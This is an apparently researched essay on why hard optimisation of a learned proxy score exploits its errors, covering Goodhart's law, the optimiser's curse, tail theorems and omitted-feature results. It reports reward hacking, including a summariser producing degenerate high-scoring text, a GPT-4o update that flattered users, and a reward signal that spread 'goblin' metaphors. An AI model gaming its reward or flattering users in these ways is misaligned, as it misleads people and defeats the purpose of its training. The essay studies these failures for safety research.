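# Why maximising a flawed objective finds its worst errors, and how limiting optimisation strength helps

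## A goal, a score that stands in for it, and a search for the highest score

Proxy optimisation means choosing among options by a score that stands in for what people want. In AI, the score often comes from a trained model. People judge some outputs, a learning algorithm infers a scoring rule from their judgements, and a second system searches for outputs that score highly. The rule matches people's goals only roughly, and a hard enough search tends to find outputs where the mismatch is large. AI safety researchers study why this happens, when it does not, and how far limiting the search can prevent it.

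In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained language models to write short summaries of Reddit posts. Paid labellers picked the better of two summaries of the same post, and the team fitted a "reward model" to predict those choices. They then used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to make a summariser produce text that the reward model scored highly. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

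The team also trained summarisers against an earlier version of the reward model, with optimisation ranging from light to heavy, and had labellers compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the score was anti-correlated with their preferences. One Reddit user had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The heavily trained summariser's version starts "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends by cursing a "policy" that is not in his own summary. Its summaries of posts about a landlord who won't fix a fridge and a roommate who pockets rent follow almost the same template, including the triple question marks, the phrase "negatively effecting" and the closing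 "pls". Stiennon and colleagues note that these texts still convey the rough gist of each post.

### The terms

An option is anything the system could choose, here a summary. Its *true value* (V) is how good it is by the standard people care about, which for a summary is how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who hasn't read it. The optimiser, which carries out the search, cannot observe V directly, so it ranks options by the *score* (U), or proxy, which here is the reward model's output. The *error* (e) is U − V, which is positive when the score is too high. The gymnastics summary has a high U and a low V, so its error is large.

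The *reference distribution* (γ) is a distribution over ordinary options, such as those a person or an untuned model would produce. For the summariser, the natural choice is the model that had learned to imitate human summaries, which was also the starting point for reinforcement learning. *Argmax* is the rule that picks the option with the highest score. *Optimisation strength* is how far a choice rule shifts probability from the reference distribution towards high scores. It ranges from zero, when an option is drawn at random from γ, to its maximum under argmax.

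Most real systems sit somewhere in between, and Stiennon and colleagues set the position explicitly with a coefficient, β. They subtracted a penalty from each summary's score, β · log(p/p₀), where p is the summary's probability under the model in training and p₀ is its probability under the starting model. A large β keeps the summariser close to the starting model. As β shrinks towards zero, only the raw score is left to maximise. They used the penalty to stop the model from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs from drifting too far from those the reward model saw during training.

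### How comparisons become a score

Nobody has a good formula for the quality of a summary, but most people can say which of two summaries is better. The usual bridge from such choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. In the form used by *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (2024), the probability that a person prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

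P(A preferred to B) = σ(U(A) − U(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 82 times in 100. Equal scores would give 50 in 100.

Fitting starts from the known choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices likely. Stiennon and colleagues minimised the average of −log σ(U(preferred) − U(rejected)) over their comparisons, of which they released 64,832. If the labeller picked A in the example, that pair adds about 0.20 to the total. If the labeller picked B, it adds about 1.70, and training lowers A's score relative to B's.

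Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary (Stiennon and colleagues set it so that human-written summaries average 0). Calling U − V an error therefore assumes that someone has put the score U and the true value V on a common scale. When choosing between options, it matters only whether the score overrates one relative to another.

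Errors can enter before any model is fitted, because people's choices may not reflect what they care about. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that several changes combined to cause the problem, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. A model could predict those clicks perfectly and still overrate flattery. Small trials with users before the release had also looked good, which is not surprising if they mostly measured whether people liked the answers.

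The reward model can also fit the human comparisons poorly. Researchers check this by holding back some comparisons and counting how often the model ranks a pair the way the person did. The summarisation reward models did well on this test. On news articles, which were not used in their training, the larger of the two main models agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, about as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). When the researchers altered summaries by swapping who did what, the same model scored the original version higher in 97.2% of cases. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

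Held-out accuracy remains a standard check. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for example, compares reward models by their accuracy on the test set of UltraFeedback, a comparison dataset. But held-out comparisons normally come from the same pool as the training comparisons, so this check measures the score's accuracy on options like those people have already compared. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their reward model had been trained on only a "relatively narrow distribution of summaries". Even in their test on news articles, the subject matter was different but the summaries were still fairly normal.

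### The claim in three steps

The argument that hard optimisation of such a score goes wrong has three steps.

1. On ordinary options, the kind that people compared, the score tracks true value reasonably well.
2. A search for high scores moves away from those options, towards ones that the reference distribution rarely produces and that nobody checked.
3. The top of the ranking contains more than its share of overrated options, so choosing by score selects for error as well as for true value.

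Measured accuracy on held-out data is the evidence for step 1. Step 2 needs an argument for why the highest-scoring options should be abnormal rather than simply very good. Step 3 needs a statistical argument about what happens when someone picks the largest of many imperfect estimates. Decision analysts call the basic result the optimiser's curse, and it applies even when every option is ordinary.

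None of this yet shows that stronger optimisation lowers true value, because the top-scoring option might be overrated and still be the best one available. Since V = U − e, true value falls only if the error rises by more than the score does. Whether that happens depends on how errors are distributed, and we need experiments to find out how often it happens in practice. Proposals to cap optimisation strength mostly try to limit how far the search moves from ordinary options. A quantiliser, for example, samples at random from the top-scoring fraction of the reference distribution instead of taking the maximum. Its defenders have to show that staying near the reference distribution limits the damage from errors, and that the loss in score is tolerable.

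There is some evidence that a score's accuracy depends on which options it ranks. ROUGE is an older automatic measure that grades a summary by its word overlap with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the imitation-trained models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the models trained with human feedback. The learned reward models agreed with labellers 62% of the time on the latter kind of pair. Nobody had optimised those summaries for ROUGE, so the drop comes from the change in the summaries being compared and does not show whether optimising for ROUGE would select for its errors.

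In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) use theory to study cases where a reward model has low error on its data, yet optimising it produces a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy falls far short of the best achievable true value. They identify the shift in distribution during optimisation as the main source of this mismatch. They prove that a sufficiently low test error guarantees low regret in the worst case, but that for any fixed level of test error, however small, there are realistic data distributions on which the mismatch can still occur. So to judge whether a reward model is safe to optimise, a developer has to know which options the data covered as well as how accurate the model is.

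### Goodhart's law and Goodhart's Curse

Economists ran into this problem long before anyone trained a reward model. Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, and the law named after him holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If regulators require banks to hold reserves that meet an exact definition, accountants will arrange the books to satisfy it, and the reserve figure will be a worse indicator of whether the bank is sound.

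The law covers several different failures. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, separated four of them in 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, set them out more formally:

- Regressional: the score is true value plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise.
- Extremal: options with extreme scores differ in kind from ordinary ones, and the old relation between score and value no longer holds for them.
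- Causal: someone acts on the score without acting on the value, like a teacher who raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything.
- Adversarial: another party with different goals exploits the score, like the people in colonial India who (supposedly) bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Regressional and extremal Goodhart are the two variants that matter here because they require only selection by score. The causal variant also requires someone to intervene in how the score comes about, and the adversarial one requires a second party. Step 3 describes regressional Goodhart, the selection on noise that Manheim and Garrabrant regard as unavoidable whenever the score is inexact. Extremal Goodhart covers failures that occur when the search moves beyond familiar cases in step 2. They give two causes. A model fitted on a limited range of cases may be too simple to hold outside that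 range, or the world may work differently at the extremes, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge was built to measure and the readings come out too low. The gymnastics summary looks like an extremal failure, since labellers had presumably compared few summaries written in that style.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, combined Goodhart's law with the optimiser's curse and named the result Goodhart's Curse. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* states that a powerful agent which optimises a score U as a stand-in for a goal V will implicitly seek out the places where U exceeds V. This happens because the agent looks for very large values of U, which occur disproportionately where U is too high. It needs no ill will, nor any notion of V. Yudkowsky expected the problem to get worse as AI systems became more capable, because a wider search finds smaller flaws. He also thought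 it would not be enough to tell the system to treat its score as an uncertain estimate of what people want, because designers would still have to define "what people want", and the search would exploit any mistake in that definition.

A harmless recent example shows that even a small flaw in a score can become noticeable. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the signal tended to give answers containing either word higher scores than answers to the same problem without them. Reinforcement learning amplified this unintended preference. OpenAI thinks the habit also spread because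 later training reused text that the models had written.

Yudkowsky had no statement of when the curse applies. According to Arbital's entry, nobody had yet written out the exact conditions convincingly. The entry includes a counterexample from Garrabrant. If score and true value follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with a positive correlation, the option with the highest score will probably be overrated, but it will still have the highest expected true value and will most likely be very good.

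## How picking the top score picks out error

Whether Garrabrant's reassuring result carries over to other scores depends on how common very large errors are, and on which options have them.

### Why the winner is overrated

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied analysts who estimate the value of several alternatives and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They showed that even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning its error averages zero, the recommended alternative will on average be worth less than its estimate, purely because the analyst chose it for its high estimate.

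*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a simple example in which three options are all worth exactly zero. Each option's estimate is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the largest of the three estimates averages 0.85. An analyst who picks the option with the largest estimate and takes that estimate at face value expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. The gap grows to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

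The proof takes one line and works for any distribution of errors. Let A be the option with the highest score and B the option with the highest true value. Then

U(A) − V(A) ≥ U(A) − V(B) ≥ U(B) − V(B)

The first inequality holds because B is worth at least as much as A, and the second because A scores at least as high as B. The last expression is the error on B. The true values alone determine which option is B, so its error averages zero. The error on A must therefore average zero or more, and it averages more than zero whenever noise can give the top score to an option other than B.

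How large the gap gets depends on how close the options are. If the three true values are one standard deviation of the estimates apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the winner is overrated by 0.54 on average. At three standard deviations apart, those figures are 98% and 0.07. (The original paper printed 0.22 where 0.54 belongs. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction put this down to a mistake in their simulation, and the corrected figures shrink much more slowly as the options separate.)

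Errors do less damage when options share them. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the analyst will pick an overrated option. If the two errors are always the same, the chance is 50% and the winner's estimate is right on average. The summarisation reward model's bias towards length is harmful because it raises some scores and not others.

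### With normal errors, true value rises too

Now suppose that true value varies across options. Let the true value V and the error e be independent and normal, with mean 0 and variances σV² and σe² respectively. The score is U = V + e. We want to find the expected true value of an option that scores u.

Write V as kU + R, where k is a constant and R is whatever remains, and choose k so that R is uncorrelated with U. That requires Cov(V, U) = k · Var(U). Because V and e are independent, Cov(V, U) = σV² and Var(U) = σV² + σe², so k = σV² / (σV² + σe²). For jointly normal variables, uncorrelated means independent, so knowing U reveals nothing about R, which averages zero. Therefore

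E[V | U = u] = u · σV² / (σV² + σe²)

The rest of the score, u · σe² / (σV² + σe²), is expected error.

If both variances are 1, the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best of 1,000 options scores about 4.6. On average, half of that is true value and half is error, about 2.3 each. The best of a million options scores about 6.9, split the same way, so the error grows to about 3.4.

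So the error has grown from 2.3 to 3.4, as expected from the optimiser's curse, but true value has grown by the same amount. A random option is worth 0 on average, the winner of a thousand is worth 2.3 and the winner of a million is worth 3.4. In this model an option that scores 4.6 has well under one chance in a thousand of being worse than average. The top option can therefore have the largest error without being bad, which discussions of Goodhart's law often miss. A search that could measure true value directly would do better, finding an option worth 3.2 among the thousand. But because expected true value rises with u, no rule that uses only the scores does better than argmax.

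A much noisier score doesn't change the conclusion. If the error has nine times the variance of true value, the highest of 1,000 scores is about 10.2, and nine-tenths of that is error. The remaining 1.0 is true value, which is still one standard deviation better than a random pick.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy, which they described as "disciplined skepticism". The analyst treats each estimate as noisy and moves it towards the value they would have expected before seeing it. In the normal model, this means multiplying every score by k. An analyst with the best of 1,000 options then predicts 2.3 instead of 4.6, and is right on average.

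Shrinking the scores removes the disappointment, but the analyst still picks the same option, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

When some scores are noisier than others, ranking options by score can give a different order from ranking them by expected true value. Suppose true value has mean 0 and variance 1. Option A scores 3.0 with an error variance of 4, so its k is 1/5 and its expected true value is 0.6. Option B scores 2.0 with an error variance of 0.25, so its k is 4/5 and its expected true value is 1.6. Argmax picks A, even though B has the higher expected true value. The order can also change when options come from classes with different average true values. If k is 1/2 for every option, one that scores 3.0 in a class that averages 0 has an expected true value of 1.5, while one that scores 2.5 in a class that averages 2 has an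 expected true value of 2.25.

This matters for learned scores, since a reward model is presumably less reliable on text unlike anything people compared. A designer who knew how much reliability dropped could discount unfamiliar options by the right amount and go on maximising. But this requires probability distributions, and Ben-Haim asks in his notes where they would come from. Smith and Winkler's remedy removes disappointment only as judged by the analyst's own prior. If that prior understates how wrong the score can be on unfamiliar options, their shrunken scores will still be too high.

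Being unsure about the error isn't, by itself, a reason to stop maximising, as the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong points out in *All I know is Goodhart*. He imagines an agent that knows only that its score may differ from the true goal. The agent thinks each possible pattern of errors is as likely as its opposite, in which every overrated plan is underrated by the same amount and vice versa. Each plan's expected error is then zero, so its expected true value equals its score, and the agent maximises the score as if it had no doubts.

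Armstrong thinks people usually know more than this. His example is a factory whose score counts straight pieces of metal when its owners want nails. A powerful optimiser would turn out vast amounts of metal and hardly any nails. The mirror image of that error would need owners whose true goal was twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, and nobody wants that. People expect that maximising the score would leave them worse off than some default plan would. In symbols,

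e(maximising plan) − e(default plan) > U(maximising plan) − U(default plan)

An agent that accepts this inequality can no longer treat errors as symmetric, so it subtracts an expected error that differs from plan to plan and stops blindly maximising the score. It is doubtful that this helps much. A commenter on the post objected that the inequality counts against only one plan, and that the agent may move to another plan with a very high score, about which the inequality gives little information. Armstrong himself says that the agent would need other information to find a good plan.

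### A rare, large error

The normal model is reassuring partly because normal errors are almost never huge. Suppose true value is standard normal and the score is exactly right for all but one option in 10,000. These flawed options are of ordinary quality, worth 0 on average, but each scores 20, so the score overrates them by an average of 20 standard deviations.

This score is excellent by the usual checks. Its correlation with true value is 0.98, compared with 0.71 in the normal model with equal variances. About four in five tests on 1,000 held-out pairs would contain no flawed option.

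Under best-of-n, a flawed option wins if one turns up among the n draws. The chance that none does is 0.9999ⁿ, which is 99% for 100 draws, 90% for 1,000, 37% for 10,000 and practically zero for 100,000. When none turns up, the rule picks the draw with the highest true value. The expected true value is therefore about 0.90 × 3.24, or 2.9, for 1,000 draws and 0.37 × 3.85, or 1.4, for 10,000. The table compares these results with the normal model and with a variant discussed below.

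| Options drawn | Normal error, same variance as true value | One in 10,000 scores 20, whatever its value | One in 10,000 scores its true value plus 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

Selecting by the better score gives much better results than selecting by the other score in a light search, but much worse results in a heavy one. The true value of the selected option peaks at around 1,000 draws. By 100,000 draws, the selected option has a score of 20 but is no better than a random one.

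The effect of a flaw depends heavily on its details. In the last column, the score still ranks the flawed options by true value, so a good one scores 22 and a poor one 19. Once the search is large enough to include many flawed options, it finds the best of them, and true value climbs again. The score is then still useful, but searching 10,000 times n options does only about as well as searching n options with a perfect score.

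### What the tails decide

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both outcomes. Their paper is mainly about penalties on distance from a reference model, but two of its theorems use a simpler picture of optimisation, in which the system draws at random from all options that score at least t. Optimisation gets stronger as t rises. In both theorems, error and true value are independent.

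Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. It assumes that true value has a finite mean and that the error is subexponential, which is slightly stricter than heavy-tailed: when the sum of two independent errors is enormous, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. True value must also have a clearly lighter tail than the error. Precisely, tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(e > t) must go to zero for some p greater than 1. Then

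E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

In the limit, selecting on the score is no better than drawing at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

This happens because a good option is barely more likely than a mediocre one to reach a high threshold. An option worth 0 needs an error of at least t, and an option worth 2 needs an error of at least t − 2. If the chance of an error above x falls off as 1/x³, the option worth 2 is about 6% more likely to reach a threshold of 100, since (100/98)³ ≈ 1.06, but only 0.6% more likely to reach a threshold of 1,000. The tail is so flat at high thresholds that the options above them look like a random sample with huge errors attached. An option could also reach the threshold by being extraordinarily good, or by combining a moderately high value with a moderately high error, but under the theorem's assumptions both routes become negligible as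 t grows.

Theorem 6 covers errors with very thin tails. It applies when P(e > t + 1) / P(e > t) goes to zero as t rises, as it does for a normal distribution, and when true value has a finite mean and no upper limit. The expected true value given a score above t, E[V | U > t], then grows without limit as t rises.

The same comparison explains this result. With standard normal errors and t = 5, an option worth 2 is about 4,700 times likelier to pass than an option worth 0. At t = 10, it is about 80 million times likelier. For any true value c, an option below c needs an error of more than t − c to pass, while an option above c + 1 can pass with an error one unit smaller. As t rises, the smaller error becomes far more likely relative to the larger one, so the share of selected options below c approaches zero. Because this holds for every c, the expected true value of the selected options grows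 without limit.

Both theorems describe a limit, and a real search stops before reaching it. In the last column of the table, the flawed options have an error of 20 whatever their value, and no error is larger. The argument of Theorem 6 therefore applies, and true value eventually grows without bound, but it falls by half between 1,000 and 100,000 draws.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. In most runs, true value had twice the standard deviation of the error, so ordinary differences in score mostly reflected real differences in value. With normal errors, the true value of the top-scoring draw rose steadily with n. With lognormal or Student's t errors, which are heavy-tailed, it rose and then fell, and in five of six cases the decline began at roughly 100 to 1,000 draws. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite,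 it never got significantly above zero.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached a similar conclusion by asking whether score and true value are still correlated among the top-scoring options. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation becomes useless and strong when it becomes harmful. When true value and error are both normally distributed, the correlation at the top goes to zero, but extremely slowly, and expected true value keeps rising. When true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, expected true value rises to a plateau. This happens because an exponential tail falls by the same factor with each equal step, so a higher threshold favours good options no more than a lower one did.

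If the error follows a power law instead, true value rises, falls, and ends up where it started. While it falls, score and value are negatively correlated among the top options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang attribute this to how far power-law errors overshoot the minimum needed to pass a threshold. Suppose errors above x average 1.67x, and an option must score at least 10 to pass. An option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10, so if it passes, its score averages 16.7. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, which averages 15, so its score averages 16, lower than that of the worse option.

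They also derive a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be in this setting. When score and value have a correlation of 0.9, the trouble can start when one selects more narrowly than the top 49%. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. I would not apply these numbers to other settings, because they rely on true value having a maximum, which leaves little to gain at the top. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave true value a power-law tail thinner than the error's, the harm began only around the top one in four million. When true value has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top options tends to 1, because an extreme score then usually belongs to an extremely good option.

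### When the error depends on the value

All of these results except the first column of rare errors assume that error and true value are independent. It is not enough for errors to be light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. Let V be standard normal. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Outside that range the score is exact.

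An excellent option can then score 10 only by being worth 10, which practically never happens. A mediocre option can score 10 with an error of about 10, or five standard deviations, which is rare but much more likely. So mediocre options come to dominate the top of the ranking. Kwa and colleagues state that expected true value goes to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, because the noisy options closest to V = 1 need the smallest error to reach the threshold, and that advantage becomes decisive as the threshold rises, as in Theorem 6. Their conclusion still holds, because expected true value levels off at 1 instead of growing without limit, as it would if error were independent of true value.

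El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a worse case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has slightly heavier tails for worse options. As selection tightens, it increasingly favours the options with the heaviest-tailed errors, and the expected true value of the selected option goes to minus infinity. Checking the average error, or its spread, separately for good and bad options would not reveal the problem.

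Dependence can also be harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let true value and error be jointly normal with covariance c. For a high threshold m,

E[V | U > m] ≈ m · (σV² + c) / (σV² + σe² + 2c)

This grows with m as long as σV² + c is positive, meaning that score and true value are positively correlated. This is Garrabrant's example with correlated errors allowed. In a second model, with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large where true value is small, they find that true value sinks to its minimum and, oddly, sinks faster when the error's tail is lighter. So once error and value are linked, tail weight alone is a poor guide to how much true value is lost.

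A more practical version concerns questions with right and wrong answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both kinds of answer have normal scores. Correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers are more spread out. For small n the average decides the contest and accuracy improves. For large n the spread decides it, and accuracy falls to zero, although neither tail is heavy. The incorrect answers catch up at roughly

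n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with c for correct and w for wrong. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. Halve the difference in spread and it is about 3,000. Yano and colleagues report that real reward-model scores are consistent with their predictions.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

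Kwa and colleagues tried to find out whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors by testing two of them, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one called Starling 7B-alpha. They had both models score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They also had Starling score 16,000 short sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat, an ordinary chat model.

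The Pythia model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on text generated by Llama both looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random text were harder to interpret, because their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's and one outlier could indicate a heavy-tailed distribution. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama sample, since a chat model is a more sensible starting point than random tokens.

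Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high scores directly. They adapted a method for finding text that breaks a chatbot's safeguards, using it to change a sequence token by token to raise its score. After 1,000 steps, the best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text. Llama would produce that sequence with a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁸². The search did not find a region of enormous scores, though the reward model may still have one. They conclude that the scores are consistent with light-tailed errors.

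Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores that a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, gave to a small Llama model's work on competition mathematics. In nine examples beyond the original two, the scores as a whole were lopsided and had several peaks, but the top 20% fitted a normal curve closely. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared several reward models and found that their scores differed strikingly in scale and range, and were all skewed towards high values. This skew is a reason not to assume that every reward model behaves like Starling, although a skewed distribution need not have a heavy tail.

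I don't think these measurements settle whether hard optimisation is safe. The samples are small compared with the searches people worry about. A sample of 16,000 would have about a 20% chance of missing the one-in-10,000 flaw above, and a 98% chance of missing a one-in-a-million flaw. We can learn even less about the top millionth of a distribution from its top 20%. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and that a stronger search might find something theirs did not.

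Estimates of tail weight are also fragile. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied scores for text toxicity rather than reward models, but the same statistical problems apply to both. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to a language model seemed to make the tail of its toxicity scores much heavier. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank by a factor of about 30, to almost nothing. The estimates also depended on the scale used. When the scores were expressed as probabilities, all four models seemed to have very heavy tails, one even heavier than the other three. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, all four tails came out light.

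That conversion doesn't change the ranking of the texts, which points to a deeper problem with judging safety from a histogram of scores. Argmax and best-of-n use only the ranking, and an order-preserving transformation can make a score's tail heavier or lighter without changing which option wins. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes using one to make a reward heavy-tailed on purpose. In the one-in-10,000 example, compressing the scores so that flawed options get 6 instead of 20 would make the tail look much lighter, but the search would still pick a flawed option every time one turned up.

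Finally, the theorems are about errors, but the measurements are of scores. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error. This seems right, since a heavy-tailed error could give a light-tailed score only if the true value cancelled it out. But light tails rule out overoptimisation only if error and true value are also independent, and other researchers have measured overoptimisation in learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true value are dependent, since the features of a text that raise its error may also be ones people dislike. They also consider it possible that a better search would find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the models in the earlier experiments had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones do not.

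## Why the highest-scoring options are abnormal

A top-scoring option tends to be strange as well as overrated, for at least three reasons. The score may leave out things people care about, it may come from a model that wasn't trained on such options, or it may measure probability, and the most probable item is often untypical. Each reason depends on its own assumptions.

### Omitted features get sacrificed

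Suppose someone splits a budget of 10 between two goods, x and y. They value both according to V = ln x + ln y, so an extra unit of either good matters more when they have less of it. The score, U = ln x, counts only the first good. The error is U − V = −ln y, which grows without limit as y approaches zero.

| x, y | Score U | True value V |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5, 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
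| 8, 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9.9, 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.999, 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

An optimiser that starts at (2, 8) moves money from y to x. At first the owner benefits, because x is the scarcer good, and true value peaks at (5, 5). At (8, 2) true value is back where it started, and the score has made 86% of its possible rise. Over the remaining 14%, true value falls without limit. Between the last two rows, the score rises by only 0.01 while true value falls by 4.6. The optimiser still makes this change because y has no weight in its score.

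Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. They describe the world by a list of attributes, each with a minimum value. True value is continuous and rises with every attribute. A cost function also rises with every attribute, and a state is feasible only if its cost stays within a limit. The score is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one.

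Their first theorem is that when an optimiser settles on a state with the highest possible score, every attribute omitted from the score is at its minimum. If one were higher, the optimiser could lower it a little, spend the saved resources on an attribute that is included, and get a higher score.

That need not be a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, because the floor might be tolerable. Their second theorem gives the condition under which it is a disaster. For every level u, the states that satisfy the resource limit and have a true value of at least u must form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the limit or is bad. This condition holds if and only if, for any level u, any incomplete score and any omitted attribute, a low enough floor for that attribute guarantees that optimisation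 eventually leaves true value no higher than u. The result does not depend on which search algorithm the optimiser uses.

The budget example meets the condition if we treat ln x and ln y as the attributes. True value is then their sum, and ln y has no lower bound.

Diminishing returns help make the condition plausible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if the value gained per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. Their result assumes that value and cost are both sums over the attributes, and that every attribute always costs at least some minimum amount per unit.

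Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each attribute has a numerical value, and true value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The best feasible state has each attribute at 5, for a total of 20. If the score counts only revenue and engagement quality, maximising it raises those two to 7.07 each and leaves the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. A platform that started at 2, 2, 6 and 6, a total of 16, would end up worse off. In the simulation, true value rose, levelled off and then fell below its starting point, whichever two attributes the score included.

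In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth raises two objections to the compactness condition. The first is that the theorem applies only if the floors are low enough, and they might not be. In the budget example, if y cannot fall below 3, the optimiser stops at (7, 3), where true value is 3.04 and the owner is better off than at the start. If the floor is 1, it stops at (9, 1), where true value is 2.20 and the owner is worse off.

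His other objection is that compactness rules out any measure of true value that has a lower limit. With such a measure, there is some level u that every affordable state meets, and the set of affordable states is unbounded, so it isn't compact. But an incomplete score can do harm even when true value has a lower limit.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds when every feasible state with the highest true value has at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximising the score then never reaches the best state. *Actual Balance* holds when some omitted feature is above its floor now and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Maximising the score then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. In the budget example, Minimal Balance holds whether the floor is 1 or 3, because the best split is (5,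 5) and 5 is above both. Starting from (2, 8), Actual Balance holds if the floor is 1 but fails if it is 3.

Actual Balance seems the better condition, because it compares the outcome with the status quo and people can check it without knowing how bad the worst case is. It needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, not numerical values. It doesn't determine how soon true value starts to fall. Neth acknowledges that his results concern the long run, and that true value may rise for some time first or fall from the beginning.

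An omission can also be harmless. In one of Neth's examples, the budget is 5, true value is x + 2y and the score is y. Spending everything on y is still the best choice, because y is always the better use of the budget. The argument applies only when the best outcome includes some of the omitted features and those features compete with the measured ones for a limited resource. If the optimiser could hold every omitted feature constant, a suitable score would rise only when true value did. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove this, but concede that it is hard to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of features.

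### A learned score is unchecked where there were no data

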